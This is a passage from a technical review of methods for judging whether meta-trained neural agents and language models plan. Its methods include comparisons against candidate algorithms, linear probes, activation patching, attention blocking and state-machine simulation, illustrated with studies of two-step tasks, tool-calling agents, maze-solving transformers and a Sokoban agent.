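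A simpler rule from the same paper uses only the place and outcome of the last trial. It also produces the model-based pattern, but a regression that includes earlier trials identifies it, because those trials don't affect its choices.

An ordinary model-free learner can partly reproduce the pattern because its earlier learning influences both its current choice and its next one. In Wang and colleagues' version, the better action leads to a rare, unrewarded trial 22.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for the worse action. A learner that already favours the better action will usually have taken it before such a trial, and will often take it again. Akam and colleagues corrected for this by adding a regression term for the tendency to repeat correct choices. In their simulations, the term removed the false effect from a model-free learner and left about two thirds of the true effect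 in a model-based one. Wang and colleagues used the conventional analysis, and the good state stayed the same throughout each episode, so the artefact may have strengthened their result. The artefact is unlikely to explain the whole result, since a plain model-free learner should also repeat its choice more often after a reward, whether the transition was common or rare.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged the objection and suspected that their network worked in a model-free way, with a suitable representation of the task. Later work on mice makes this combination more plausible. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) reproduced data from a two-step task with a network in which one part tracked hidden states by predicting observations and another learned values and actions from reward prediction errors. Scholl's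 example is therefore good evidence that the agent used the task's structure, but very weak evidence that it planned.

### Changing the task to separate them

In *Been There, Done That*, Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) gave a similar agent a store of its own past memory states and trained it on an episodic two-step task. The good state had a 10 percent chance of changing on each trial. In the second half of each run of 100 trials, every trial began with a cue from an earlier trial. If the agent reached the same state as in that earlier trial, it always got the same reward.

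Ritter and colleagues considered four strategies: model-free or model-based control, each using either the previous trial or the cued one. They modelled the agent's choices as a weighted sum of the action values from all four and estimated the weights by maximum likelihood. Without cues, the agent relied on both strategies that use the previous trial. With cues, it also used model-based control from the cued trial, but not model-free control from that trial.

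This result helps to establish which memory guided the agent, because the cued trial could be far in the past, but it doesn't show whether the agent looked ahead. Ritter and colleagues describe changes in the reward probabilities but none in the transitions, so the agent could again have followed a fixed rule instead of planning. For instance, if the cued trial was rewarded in state A, the agent could take the action it had learned to associate with A. The list of strategies also didn't include a latent-state agent, whose choices would mostly have increased the weights of the model-based strategies.

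Reversing the transitions is a better test. After a reversal, action 2 becomes the usual way to reach A, so a fixed rule that maps the good state to an action fails. Akam and colleagues suggested this test in 2015, and Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) ran it on mice in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. The mice behaved very differently when the transitions could reverse than when they were fixed, which suggests that they used different strategies in the two versions.

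The expected stay pattern changes as well. A model-based learner now has to learn the transitions, and a common transition gives it a reason to repeat an action by confirming that the action leads where it expected. In the mouse experiment, both rewards and common transitions made staying more likely. The interaction between them, the usual sign of model-based control, had no detectable effect on the next choice but did affect later ones. The best-fitting model combined model-based and model-free control. A researcher who changes the task therefore has to simulate every candidate strategy on the new version to find out what choices it would produce.

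Reversing the transitions only at test time would not reliably distinguish a meta-trained agent that plans from one that follows a fixed rule, because a planner with the transition probabilities stored in its weights would also fail. The transitions have to vary during training too, so that a planner learns to infer them or read them from its observations. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) describes a two-step task with explicit cues for the reversals, so an agent can read the current transitions from its observations.

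Even then, an agent could follow a larger fixed rule. Two possible good states and two sets of transitions give only four combinations, so it could store an action for each. This becomes much harder if every episode has its own probabilities and the agent is tested on probabilities it hasn't seen before.

### Choosing the test histories in advance

Wu and colleagues built an environment of this kind, in which the agent has to identify one of four hidden targets. It has six tools and, in training, can make at most two to four calls before it answers. Each call returns one of three results, with probabilities that depend on the target. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer earns 1, reduced by a few percent for each unit of the calls' total cost. The prompt gives all the probabilities and costs, which vary between episodes along with the tool labels.

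The candidate algorithms all update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but choose differently:

- Full planning considers every possible result of every remaining call and earns the highest possible return.
- Two-step look-ahead plans as if at most two calls remained, then plans again after each result.
- One-step look-ahead, also called the knowledge gradient, chooses as if it had to answer straight after the next call.
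- Entropy reduction picks the tool that removes the most uncertainty per unit of cost.
- A fixed plan sets the whole sequence of calls before seeing any results.

On 256 tasks, full planning earned an average return of 0.770, compared with 0.716 for one-step look-ahead and 0.683 for the best fixed plan. One-step look-ahead is a close rival because it earns 93 percent of full planning's return.

One-step look-ahead and full planning choose different first tools in the following simplified task, so its start is a separating history. The four targets are equally likely and calls carry no penalty. One tool reveals which pair contains the target, and each pair has a specialist tool that can then identify it. Another tool names the target directly but is right only 60 percent of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three targets. With two calls left, one-step look-ahead picks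 the direct tool, because it gives a 0.6 chance of a correct answer after one call, compared with 0.5 for the pair tool. Full planning picks the pair tool, because the specialist can then identify the target with certainty. Starting with the direct tool gives only about a 0.73 chance of a correct answer, even with the best second call.

Wu and colleagues searched for such histories systematically. They generated 200,000 tasks and had a random policy and every candidate except two-step look-ahead choose the calls. They kept the histories after which at least two candidates differed clearly, then selected 4,096 of them, balancing the kinds of disagreement. They fixed this set before evaluating any trained agent. A researcher who chose the histories afterwards could favour a preferred candidate, even unintentionally.

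For each history, they computed the total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities and each candidate's, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the agent calls a certain tool with probability 0.7 and the candidate calls it with probability 0.9, and both otherwise answer, the distance is 0.2. The average over all histories is the agent's distance from that candidate.

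### When the nearest candidate is secure

Suppose the agent's true distance from one candidate is at most $\varepsilon$, and all the candidates are at least $\Delta$ apart. The agent must then be at least $\Delta - \varepsilon$ from every other candidate, since otherwise there would be a shortcut between two candidates that passes through the agent. If each measurement can be wrong by up to $\zeta$, the measured distance from the right candidate is at most $\varepsilon + \zeta$, and from any other it is at least $\Delta - \varepsilon - \zeta$. The right candidate is therefore sure to come out nearest when

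$$\Delta > 2\varepsilon + 2\zeta$$

If the candidates are 0.20 apart, the agent is 0.05 from one of them and the measurement error is at most 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.14 and the condition holds. The agent's measured distance is at most 0.07 from the right candidate and at least 0.13 from any other. If the candidates were only 0.12 apart, its measured distance from a wrong one could be as low as 0.05, so the wrong one could appear closer.

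Wu and colleagues selected each history for the largest disagreement between any two candidates. This doesn't guarantee that every pair differs enough on average, and they don't claim that their test set meets this condition.

### What different rewards produced

Wu and colleagues trained transformers in four ways, with five training runs each:

- Outcome reward came only with the final answer.
- One-step process reward scored each call as soon as its result arrived, by the gain in confidence and certainty after allowing for cost. Training ignored all later scores.
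- Outcome-preserving process reward combined the outcome reward with a score for each step. The scores added up in such a way that they changed the value of every available action by the same amount, so the best actions stayed the same.
- Distillation trained the network to imitate the action probabilities of full planning.

The average distances on the fixed test set were as follows, with the smallest in each row in bold:

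| Training | Full planning | Two-step look-ahead | One-step look-ahead | Entropy reduction | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | **0.043** | 0.081 | 0.182 | 0.249 | 0.286 |
| Outcome-preserving process reward | **0.046** | 0.084 | 0.184 | 0.254 | 0.289 |
| One-step process reward | 0.219 | 0.174 | **0.047** | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| Distillation | **0.018** | 0.075 | 0.214 | 0.267 | 0.301 |

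Distillation is a positive control because the experimenters knew which strategy the network had learned to imitate. The test identified that strategy. In separate tests, networks distilled from UCB and from Q-learning came within 0.009 and 0.016 of their teachers, respectively, while untrained networks were more than 0.4 away.

The distilled network is 0.018 from full planning and 0.214 from one-step look-ahead, so those two candidates are at least 0.196 apart. This is far more than 0.086, twice the outcome-trained agents' distance from full planning, so the guarantee rules out one-step look-ahead as a serious rival for them. The distilled network is also 0.075 from two-step look-ahead, so full planning and two-step look-ahead are at most 0.093 apart. Because this leaves almost no room for measurement error, the preference for full planning over two-step look-ahead rests on the measured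 difference of 0.038, which had a standard deviation of 0.008 across the five runs.

Part of each distance may reflect how random the agent's choices are. Wu and colleagues softened the planning candidates to divide their choices between actions of similar value. If two actions are worth 0.70 and 0.69, the softened planner takes the better one only 62 percent of the time, so an agent that always takes it is 0.38 away from the planner on that history. To avoid this problem, they also compared top choices on 1,024 histories where full planning and one-step look-ahead clearly prefer different actions. Agents trained on outcome reward agreed with full planning on 88.7 percent of these histories and with one-step look-ahead on 8.1 percent. For agents trained on one-step process reward, the figures were 11.4 and 86.5 percent.

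A further test raised the number of remaining calls in the prompt from two to four and kept the evidence and available actions the same. Under full planning, action probabilities change by 0.204 on average, because a tool may be worth more when other calls can follow it. The outcome-trained agents changed theirs by 0.187, and the agents trained on one-step process reward changed theirs by only 0.021. This is stronger evidence than the distances alone, because changing one fact in the prompt had the effect that planning predicts. Simple probes recovered the probabilities of the targets about equally well from both kinds of agent, so the difference probably lies in how they used the evidence.

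These agents had trained with at most four calls. On tasks that allowed six, the outcome-trained agents earned only 0.019 less than full planning. But they made more than four calls in just 5 percent of episodes, so most episodes were no longer than those in training.

The agents' strategy also depended on the scoring rule for the process reward. Wu and colleagues tried twelve versions, all without credit for later scores. When confidence in the best answer made up at least three quarters of the score's weight, the agents were always closest to one-step look-ahead. When confidence and overall certainty had equal weight, the agents were closest to entropy reduction in three of four versions, and in the fourth the closest strategy varied between training runs.

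### From one-step look-ahead to full planning

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues kept the scoring rule fixed and varied the credit discount, which sets how much later scores count towards the current action. They chose a rule for which the best policy is one-step look-ahead when the discount is 0 and full planning when it is 1. The agreement figures below come from the 1,024 histories, and the nearest candidate comes from the larger test set:

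| Credit discount | Agreement with full planning | Agreement with one-step look-ahead | Nearest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 90.5% | One-step look-ahead |
| 0.25 | 9.1% | 87.3% | One-step look-ahead |
| 0.50 | 21.0% | 72.1% | One-step look-ahead |
| 0.70 | 49.0% | 42.4% | Two-step look-ahead |
| 0.85 | 76.7% | 17.5% | Two-step look-ahead |
| 0.90 | 84.3% | 11.4% | Full planning in three runs, two-step look-ahead in two |
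| 0.95 | 87.8% | 8.8% | Full planning |
| 1 | 87.9% | 8.8% | Full planning |

Between discounts of 0.50 and 0.70, behaviour went from agreeing more with one-step look-ahead to agreeing more with full planning. We would expect a change in this range from the training reward. Wu and colleagues calculated that the action with the highest discounted reward was not the best for the final outcome on 836 of the 1,024 histories at a discount of 0.50, on 482 at 0.70 and on none at 0.95.

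The last column shows how much the answer depends on the list of candidates. Two-step look-ahead was the closest candidate to the agents, at a distance of 0.077 at 0.70 and 0.063 at 0.85. Without it on the list, a researcher would have named one-step look-ahead at 0.70, where the agents were 0.118 from it and 0.128 from full planning, but full planning at 0.85. An unlisted algorithm could be closer still, which is one reason to look for methods that recover a strategy without a list.

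Closeness also doesn't show how the network arrives at its choices. As on the informative-arm bandit, a stored rule and an explicit comparison of the options could lead to the same actions, and then no choice of histories would separate them. Wu and colleagues therefore claim only that their test identifies the closest policy among the candidates, not a unique internal algorithm.

### The same contrast in a language model

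Wu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts described the same tasks in ordinary sentences and still gave all the probabilities. The model chose each action with a single token and wrote no reasoning. After training, Wu and colleagues tested it both on the wordings used in training and on new ones:

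| Training | Wording | Full planning | Two-step look-ahead | One-step look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Familiar | **0.131** | 0.155 | 0.191 |
| Outcome reward | New | **0.178** | 0.206 | 0.245 |
| One-step process reward | Familiar | 0.268 | 0.229 | **0.114** |
| One-step process reward | New | 0.277 | 0.244 | **0.153** |
| Distillation | Familiar | **0.082** | 0.089 | 0.127 |
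| Distillation | New | **0.104** | 0.123 | 0.143 |

The nearest candidates were the same as in the smaller networks, and changing the wording did not affect this. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the tool descriptions so that they no longer matched the tools, returns collapsed and every version of the model was more than 0.65 from all the candidates. The model was therefore using the content of the descriptions.

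The match with each candidate is looser here. On the familiar wordings, the distilled model's distances imply that full planning and one-step look-ahead are at most 0.209 apart. Twice the outcome-trained model's distance from full planning is 0.262, so the guarantee fails even for these two candidates. The contrast between the training rewards is better supported. Replacing outcome reward with one-step process reward increased the model's distance from full planning from 0.131 to 0.268 and reduced its distance from one-step look-ahead from 0.191 to 0.114.

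## Read the agent's memory and test whether it drives action

When a stored rule and an explicit comparison of the options lead to the same choices, a researcher has to look inside the network to tell which one the agent is using. In *From Memories to Maps*, Ching Fang and Kanaka Rajan looked inside a meta-trained agent that finds rewards in unfamiliar mazes. They read the network's activity, then interfered with it to see what the agent's actions depended on.

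### The agent and its mazes

The agent is a three-layer transformer. Its input is a set of memory tokens and a query token. Each memory token records the state, action, next state and reward from one step of exploration. The query token contains the agent's current state, and the network turns the query's final activity into an action. In every layer, tokens take in information from one another through attention, a weighted average in which better-matching tokens get more weight. Information from exploring the current maze can affect the action only if the query reads it from the memory tokens.

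Fang and Rajan used two kinds of maze: a 5 by 5 grid and a binary tree with 127 states. In the tree, each state branches into two more, down to 64 leaves on the seventh level, and the agent can move to the left child, the right child or the parent. The agent perceives each state as a list of numbers, called a sensory code. The test mazes used codes it had not seen in training, so it couldn't recognise a place from what its weights had stored and had to work out from its memories how the places were connected.

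The outer loop was decision pretraining, and the agent was given its exploration data, so we can't learn from this experiment how an agent would explore. An ideally trained agent of this kind samples from its posterior over tasks, but Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, found that actual trained agents violated two necessary conditions for posterior sampling on bandits. In this experiment, the training labels were optimal moves, so the agent's skill at choosing them is not an emergent strategy. But the loss applied only to the query's output and had no term for maps, distances or coordinates, so any such structure in the network is emergent.

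Once the memories contained a single reward, the agent's return was close to the maximum. One reward was also enough in Dark Room, where the agent saw its own coordinates, but in this task it had to find its way through places with unfamiliar codes.

Fang and Rajan also tested whether the agent could take shortcuts on the grid that were missing from its memories. It did so in more than 60 percent of simulations, compared with 2 percent by chance, so it was not just retracing remembered routes. The simulations used only two fixed layouts, each with 100 different sets of codes, so we don't know how well the result holds for other layouts.

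The codes may also have helped, because nearby states had similar codes. An agent could guess that a square is close to the goal if its code resembles the goal's, without learning the layout from its moves. Fang and Rajan reported testing uncorrelated codes on the trees but not on the grids.

### Looking for a map

The network's activity for each state is a long list of numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these lists vary most, and plotting the states along the top two shows how the network arranges them. This arrangement came to match the real geometry of the grids but captured only the coarse branching of the trees.

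A projection like this can be misleading, because it keeps the largest differences in the activity, and these may not be the ones the agent uses. Kernel alignment avoids discarding dimensions. The researcher makes one table $K$ of how similar the network's activity is for every pair of states, and another table $G$ of how close the states are in the maze, then calculates

$$A(K,G) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,G_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2}}$$

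The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Many versions subtract averages from the tables first.

A high alignment doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned much about the maze's layout. For example, three squares in a row might have a closeness of 1 for a square with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.25 for the two ends. A network with identical activity for all three squares holds no spatial information, yet its alignment is 0.90. A network that treats the squares as completely unrelated scores 0.85. The change in alignment as the agent gains experience is therefore more informative than its level. Fang and Rajan found that the network's representations came to reflect the structure of the maze, but acknowledged that kernel alignment is probably an imperfect measure.

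They also compared the network's activity across environments. Suppose two grids use completely different sensory codes. If the activity for the top-left square of one correlates with that for the top-left square of the other, the network has placed both grids in a common frame. A common frame is useful because the same weights turn activity into actions in every maze. The network can use its moves to orient the frame, since "up" means the same thing everywhere.

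Fang and Rajan found such alignment in both kinds of maze. In the trees it was strongest near the root and the leaves. These states may be easier to identify because the root has no parent and the leaves have no children, while states on the middle levels all allow the same three moves. A network that represented only each state's depth would also produce some alignment, so the correlation doesn't show that their network had a detailed map of the tree.

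A linear probe asks a more specific question. It predicts a chosen variable, such as a position or a distance, from the activity $h$ by

$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$$

where the researcher fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on some examples and tests the prediction on others. A simple formula leaves less room for the probe to work out the answer itself, though even untrained networks can support accurate probes. For the grids, Fang and Rajan fitted their probes on the tasks that had trained the agent. Those probes are therefore weaker evidence about how the network represents new mazes than the comparison across environments.

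### When training produces a map

Training an agent to reach goals doesn't always produce a map. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues trained the 12-layer small version of the language model GPT-2 on 4-by-4 grids whose squares had random two-letter names. The foraging model learned to predict the next step of random walks. Two other models read a walk and then had to output the shortest path from a start to a goal.

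The foraging model developed a clear map. By layer 8, a linear probe of its activity explained about 93 percent of the variance in the squares' coordinates. The shortest-path models had no comparable map. One of them, trained on walks that visited every square exactly once, had nearly identical activity for squares that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid. It solved every problem of the kind it had trained on, but only 3.6 percent of those that required crossing a 5-by-5 grid from edge to edge.

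Further training on random walks improved the other shortest-path model's performance on larger grids, but its activity still didn't form a clean grid. By the last layer, the activity formed compressed columns, which Baumgartner and colleagues think may reflect a useful structure that a linear projection can't show.

Fang and Rajan's agent formed a grid-like map even though it also trained on optimal moves towards goals. In both studies, the loss on these goal-directed tasks covered only the answer, not the experience leading up to it, so the loss can't explain the difference in results. The sensory codes might explain it, because similar codes for nearby squares give the network part of the map in advance, while random names carry no spatial information. The networks also differed in size and training data, so isolating the effect of the codes would require a grid experiment with uncorrelated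 ones.

### How memories come to hold more than the loss asks for

The loss on Fang and Rajan's agent ignored the outputs of the memory tokens, which raises the question of how training could organise their activity at all. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the training signal that shapes a token's activity into three parts:

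- Direct learning improves the prediction made at that token.
- Pre-caching improves predictions at later tokens, which read the activity through attention.
- Circuit sharing comes from the use of the same weights at every position, so a computation learned for one token also runs on the others.

In one task from Rofin and colleagues, a sequence begins with random tokens and continues with tokens that most often followed the letter A in the random part. To predict the second part, a two-layer network has to detect which random tokens come straight after an A. This information doesn't help it predict the random tokens. When the researchers blocked the training signal between positions, which removes pre-caching, the network could not learn the task.

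A similar effect appeared in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Pre-caching made a positive contribution to squares that didn't affect the next legal move, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.55 to 3.05 on the study's scale. For squares that did affect it, the interval ran from −1.99 to 0.66, which includes zero. Circuit sharing contributed more than pre-caching to both kinds of square, so a feature with no immediate use may not have developed specifically for later tokens.

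*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) contrasts pre-caching with breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current prediction that happen to help later ones. It found mostly breadcrumbs in language models about the size of GPT-2, and more pre-caching in larger ones. Breadcrumbs can't explain the activity of Fang and Rajan's memory tokens, because training never scored predictions at those tokens. That leaves pre-caching and circuit sharing. Both are compatible with their proposal that the agent stores intermediate results in its memories, but neither tells us what those results are.

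### A value that the agent may not use

A model-free agent would need the value of each action, meaning the discounted reward that follows it. Fang and Rajan could decode value from the network's activity on the grids, but straight-line distance to the goal was easier to decode than the true action-dependent value, which weakens the evidence for a model-free strategy.

State value and straight-line distance are easy to confuse because both depend on how far away the goal is. Across the 25 squares of an open grid with the goal in one corner, the number of steps to the goal and the straight-line distance have a correlation of 0.97. A probe could therefore predict the number of steps, and hence the value of each state, well from a network that represented only straight-line distance. To separate the two, one can compare squares that are the same number of steps from the goal but at different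 straight-line distances. For example, a square four steps along an edge is at distance 4, while a square two across and two up is at distance 2.8.

Distance alone also doesn't determine which way the agent should move. The squares immediately to the left and right of the goal are equally far from it but require opposite moves. An agent that chose by action values would need to assign moving right a higher value on the left square than on the right one. So the probe found information related to value, but in a form that fits a map better than a table of action values.

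A network may not use a variable even when a probe finds it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, examined a 12-layer image model that counts objects. They used activation patching, which copies part of the network's activity from one run into another. Suppose one image has two objects and another has one. If copying activity from the two-object run into the one-object run makes the network count two objects, that activity affects the count.

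In the final layers, probes could read the total with more than 90 percent accuracy from the tokens for image patches containing objects, but patching those tokens left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes could decode little about the total from the same tokens, yet patching them could change the answer. The token the model uses for its final answer held the total by the middle layers, but patching it had an effect only in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing new information into this token, so later layers could replace the patched information. They studied one trained model and 20 pairs of images, but even a few such cases show that a probe can mislead in either direction.

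Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions wrongly. They split its activity into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activity using only a few features at a time. They ranked the features by how closely each matched a probe for truth, and separately by how strongly small changes in each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

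Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. This difference is partly due to how the features were selected, because the shared features had already shown an influence on the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, with 12.2 percent of answers changing for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe-only features. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the answers, but a feature's rank in the probe was a poor guide to the size of its effect.

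### Which memories the action depends on

One way to test whether Fang and Rajan's agent planned a path when it made its choice is to look at its memories of the states between the start and the goal. Planning a path state by state requires knowing how those states connect. If the planning happens in the query, this information has to come from the memory tokens.

Integrated gradients, the first of their tests, estimate how much each part of the input contributes to an output. Let $x$ be the actual input, $x'$ a baseline with some information removed, and $F$ the network's preference for an action. The contribution of part $i$ is

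$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + s(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,ds$$

The integral averages the effect of small changes at points between the baseline and the actual input, because the effect at the actual input alone can be misleading. For instance, if an output rises with the input up to 1 and then stays flat, a small change at an input of 2 has no effect, although removing the input would lower the output from 1 to 0. The integral also covers the rising part, so it gives the input its full contribution of 1.

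Fang and Rajan found that memories of the states between the start and the goal contributed little. But their baseline $x'$ removed only the recorded actions from the input $x$, so $x_i - x'_i$ was zero for everything else, and the method could detect only what those actions contributed. A memory might still have mattered because it linked two states, even if the recorded action made no difference.

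Blocking attention avoids this limitation. The researcher sets the query's attention to chosen memory tokens to zero, so it can't read them, and checks whether the agent still picks a good move. If several memories record the same connection, the researcher must block all of them, because otherwise the query can read it from another one. The converse test lets the query read only a chosen set of tokens. If the agent still performs well, that set is sufficient.

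Like the attributions, these tests indicated that the query did not need direct access to the memories of the states in between. This is good evidence that the query does not step through a remembered path when it chooses an action.

Fang and Rajan use "decision time" to mean only the processing of the query token, so their tests are weaker evidence about the rest of the network and don't exclude planning among the memory tokens. In the first layer, a memory of the goal could take in information from memories of nearby states. The query could then read that information from the goal's memory in the second layer, even with its attention to the states in between blocked.

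### The two algorithms

From this evidence, Fang and Rajan inferred a different algorithm for each kind of maze. On the grids, the agent seems to work as follows:

1. It uses its memories to place the current state and the goal in a common coordinate system.
2. It finds the angle from the current state to the goal.
3. It takes the move closest to that angle.

If the goal is three squares to the right and one up, the angle is about 18 degrees above horizontal, so the agent moves right. After a second move right, the goal is one square to the right and one up, so either move is equally good. The agent arrives after four moves, the fewest possible.

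On an open grid, the move closest to the angle always lies on a shortest path, so an agent using this rule would choose optimal moves without considering any state along the way. The rule would also explain shortcuts through places missing from the agent's memories. Adding a wall would distinguish the rule from planning, because an agent following the angle would walk into the wall, while a planner would go around it. The test would be fair only if training had included mazes with walls.

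Angles don't help in a tree, where two leaves can be close together in a drawing but 12 moves apart. There the inferred algorithm is:

1. The network tags the memories that lie on the path from the root to the reward.
2. The query looks up the memories of its current state.
3. If they have the tag, the agent takes the left or right move that leads towards the reward.
4. If they don't, it moves to the parent.

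Suppose the reward is on a leaf in the left half of the tree and the agent starts on a leaf in the right half. No state on its way up has the tag, so it moves to the parent six times and reaches the root. It then follows the tags down to the reward in six left or right moves.

This works because few states require anything else. With the reward on a leaf, only the six states above it on the path from the root require a left or right move. The reward state requires no move, and the correct move from the other 120 states is to the parent. The agent therefore doesn't need to know exactly where it is when off the path, which may explain why the network represented the tree only coarsely.

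If the training queries covered all the states evenly, a network that always answered "parent" would match the label in 120 of the 126 states that require a move, or about 95 percent, but it would never reach a reward on a leaf. The agent's high return therefore rules out this strategy, which accuracy averaged over states would not do convincingly.

Both algorithms come from the analysis of a single network. Fang and Rajan trained networks from five random seeds with two settings of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and used the best one for their main analysis. The other networks may have learned different solutions, since Ortega and colleagues had warned that two training runs can produce networks that organise memory differently. To find out what this training setup usually produces, a researcher would have to repeat the internal tests on several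 networks, including the less successful ones.

### Whether the agent planned earlier

Fang and Rajan conclude that the agent stores intermediate results in its memory tokens and reads them when it has to act, a strategy that is neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. For the grids, this fits the evidence well. An angle requires some knowledge of the layout, but the agent doesn't have to predict a sequence of states or compare the values of different actions.

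The trees are harder to interpret. Looking up a tag resembles model-free control, since the agent follows a stored recommendation without predicting where it leads. But the network first has to create the tags. A standard Q-learner that updates one step at a time and replays the path from root to leaf needs six passes before a reward on the leaf affects its choice at the root. Fang and Rajan's agent can use a reward immediately after finding it once, with its weights fixed. To tag the right memories, the network could connect the recorded moves backwards from the reward, as a planner would.

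The planning might therefore happen before the query reads the memories, possibly in an earlier layer rather than at an earlier time, because the network may process both in the same pass. If the memory tokens can't read the query, they can't encode a route specific to the agent's current state, but they can still encode directions that work from every state. The tags and the rule of moving to the parent together provide such directions.

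Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* that a transformer can learn such a procedure. They trained a six-layer network on trees with 16 states. Given all the connections, the root and a goal leaf, the network had to output the path from the root to the goal. It did so correctly for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees.

The network worked backwards from the goal, which it copied into the token where it had to make its next prediction. It then climbed from child to parent, one level per layer, for up to five levels. For longer paths, it ran the same process at other tokens whose original content was no longer needed. These tokens stored other stretches of the path, which the network later joined to the one leading to the goal.

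Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether the stored stretches of path mattered by replacing the activity of the tokens that held them with activity from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four steps, almost none on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer ones. The network also used a simpler rule, favouring children with further branches below them. Still, the experiment shows that a network can plan in one set of tokens and use the result in another.

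Fang and Rajan's agent can't use quite the same method, because the path from the root to a leaf has six steps and its network has only three layers. Climbing one level per layer would take it at most halfway. It would have to join partial paths from several memories or find another way to recognise which states lie above the reward. Brinkmann and colleagues' results make joining partial paths plausible, but nobody has shown that this agent does it.

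One way to find out would be to block attention between the memory tokens in one layer at a time. If the network builds the tags in the first layer, blocking attention there should make the agent lose its way in the tree, while blocking it in later layers should do little harm. Baumgartner and colleagues used a similar approach to find when their foraging model stopped relying on its record of past moves. They set the activity of all the direction tokens to zero at the input to each layer in turn. On closed loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in early layers but 100 percent from layer 8 onwards. By then, the model had combined the moves into a position stored elsewhere. In the shortest-path models, accuracy recovered only gradually as they zeroed the tokens at later layers, which suggests that these models kept relying on the directions themselves.

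A stronger test is to write a different plan into the network and see whether the agent follows it. In *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent sees the whole board at every step, so the experiment does not test meta-RL. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

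Bush and colleagues first trained probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction it would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not do so. These predictions formed connected routes across the board, and they became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before acting. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's activity at squares on the short route, and the vector for the long route's first move at the corresponding square.

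The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route. For comparison, Bush and colleagues wrote in directions of similar size from probes with random weights:

| Route changed | Layer | Trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 |
| The agent's | 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 |
| The agent's | 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| A box's | 1 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
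| A box's | 2 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| A box's | 3 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results for the agent's route varied widely (standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points). Some random changes evidently steered the agent away from the short route. The trained probes were much more reliable, especially for the agent's own route, which is strong evidence that the plans influence its actions. The evidence that the agent evaluates the plans is less direct and comes mostly from examples in which it replaced a blocked or longer route with a better one.

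Fang and Rajan did not write false information into their agent's memory in this way. On a tree, a researcher could take the tag off the state below the root that leads to the reward and put it on the state on the other side. If the tags drive the agent's choices as proposed, the agent should turn the wrong way at the root. On a grid, moving the goal in the network's coordinate system should change the agent's direction by a predictable angle, even though the recorded rewards stay in place.

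## Compare the whole computation with a known algorithm

Each test on the maze agent checked one part of a proposed algorithm, such as a tag or an angle. If a researcher can write out a complete candidate algorithm, including everything it stores, one analysis can check whether the agent's whole memory changes as the algorithm's does. This requires a task simple enough to have a known solution. Without a candidate, a researcher can fit a very small network to the agent's choices and look for the algorithm in that network.

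### Two machines and a map

The ideal bandit player, which updates its counts of wins and losses and turns them into an action, is a state machine. So is a recurrent network with frozen weights, with its memory activity in place of the counts. Mikulik and colleagues compared the two with state-machine simulation, a method adapted from theoretical computer science. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if some map $\phi$ from the states of $N$ to the states of $M$ satisfies

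$$\phi\big(g_N(x,s)\big) = g_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_N(x,s) = f_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every state $s$ that $N$ can reach. Here $g$ gives a machine's next state and $f$ its output. The equation for $g$ means that you get the same result whether you let $N$ take a step and then translate its state, or translate first and let $M$ take the step. The equation for $f$ means that the outputs agree. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

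A trained network will not satisfy these equations exactly, so Mikulik and colleagues measured how close it comes:

1. Give the network and the ideal player the same inputs, and record both states at every step.
2. Train one map from the network's states to the ideal player's, and another in the opposite direction.
3. On new episodes, measure the state error, which is the mean squared difference between each mapped state and the state that the other machine actually reached.
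4. Put each mapped state into the other machine and measure the output error, which is how far its output differs from the original machine's.

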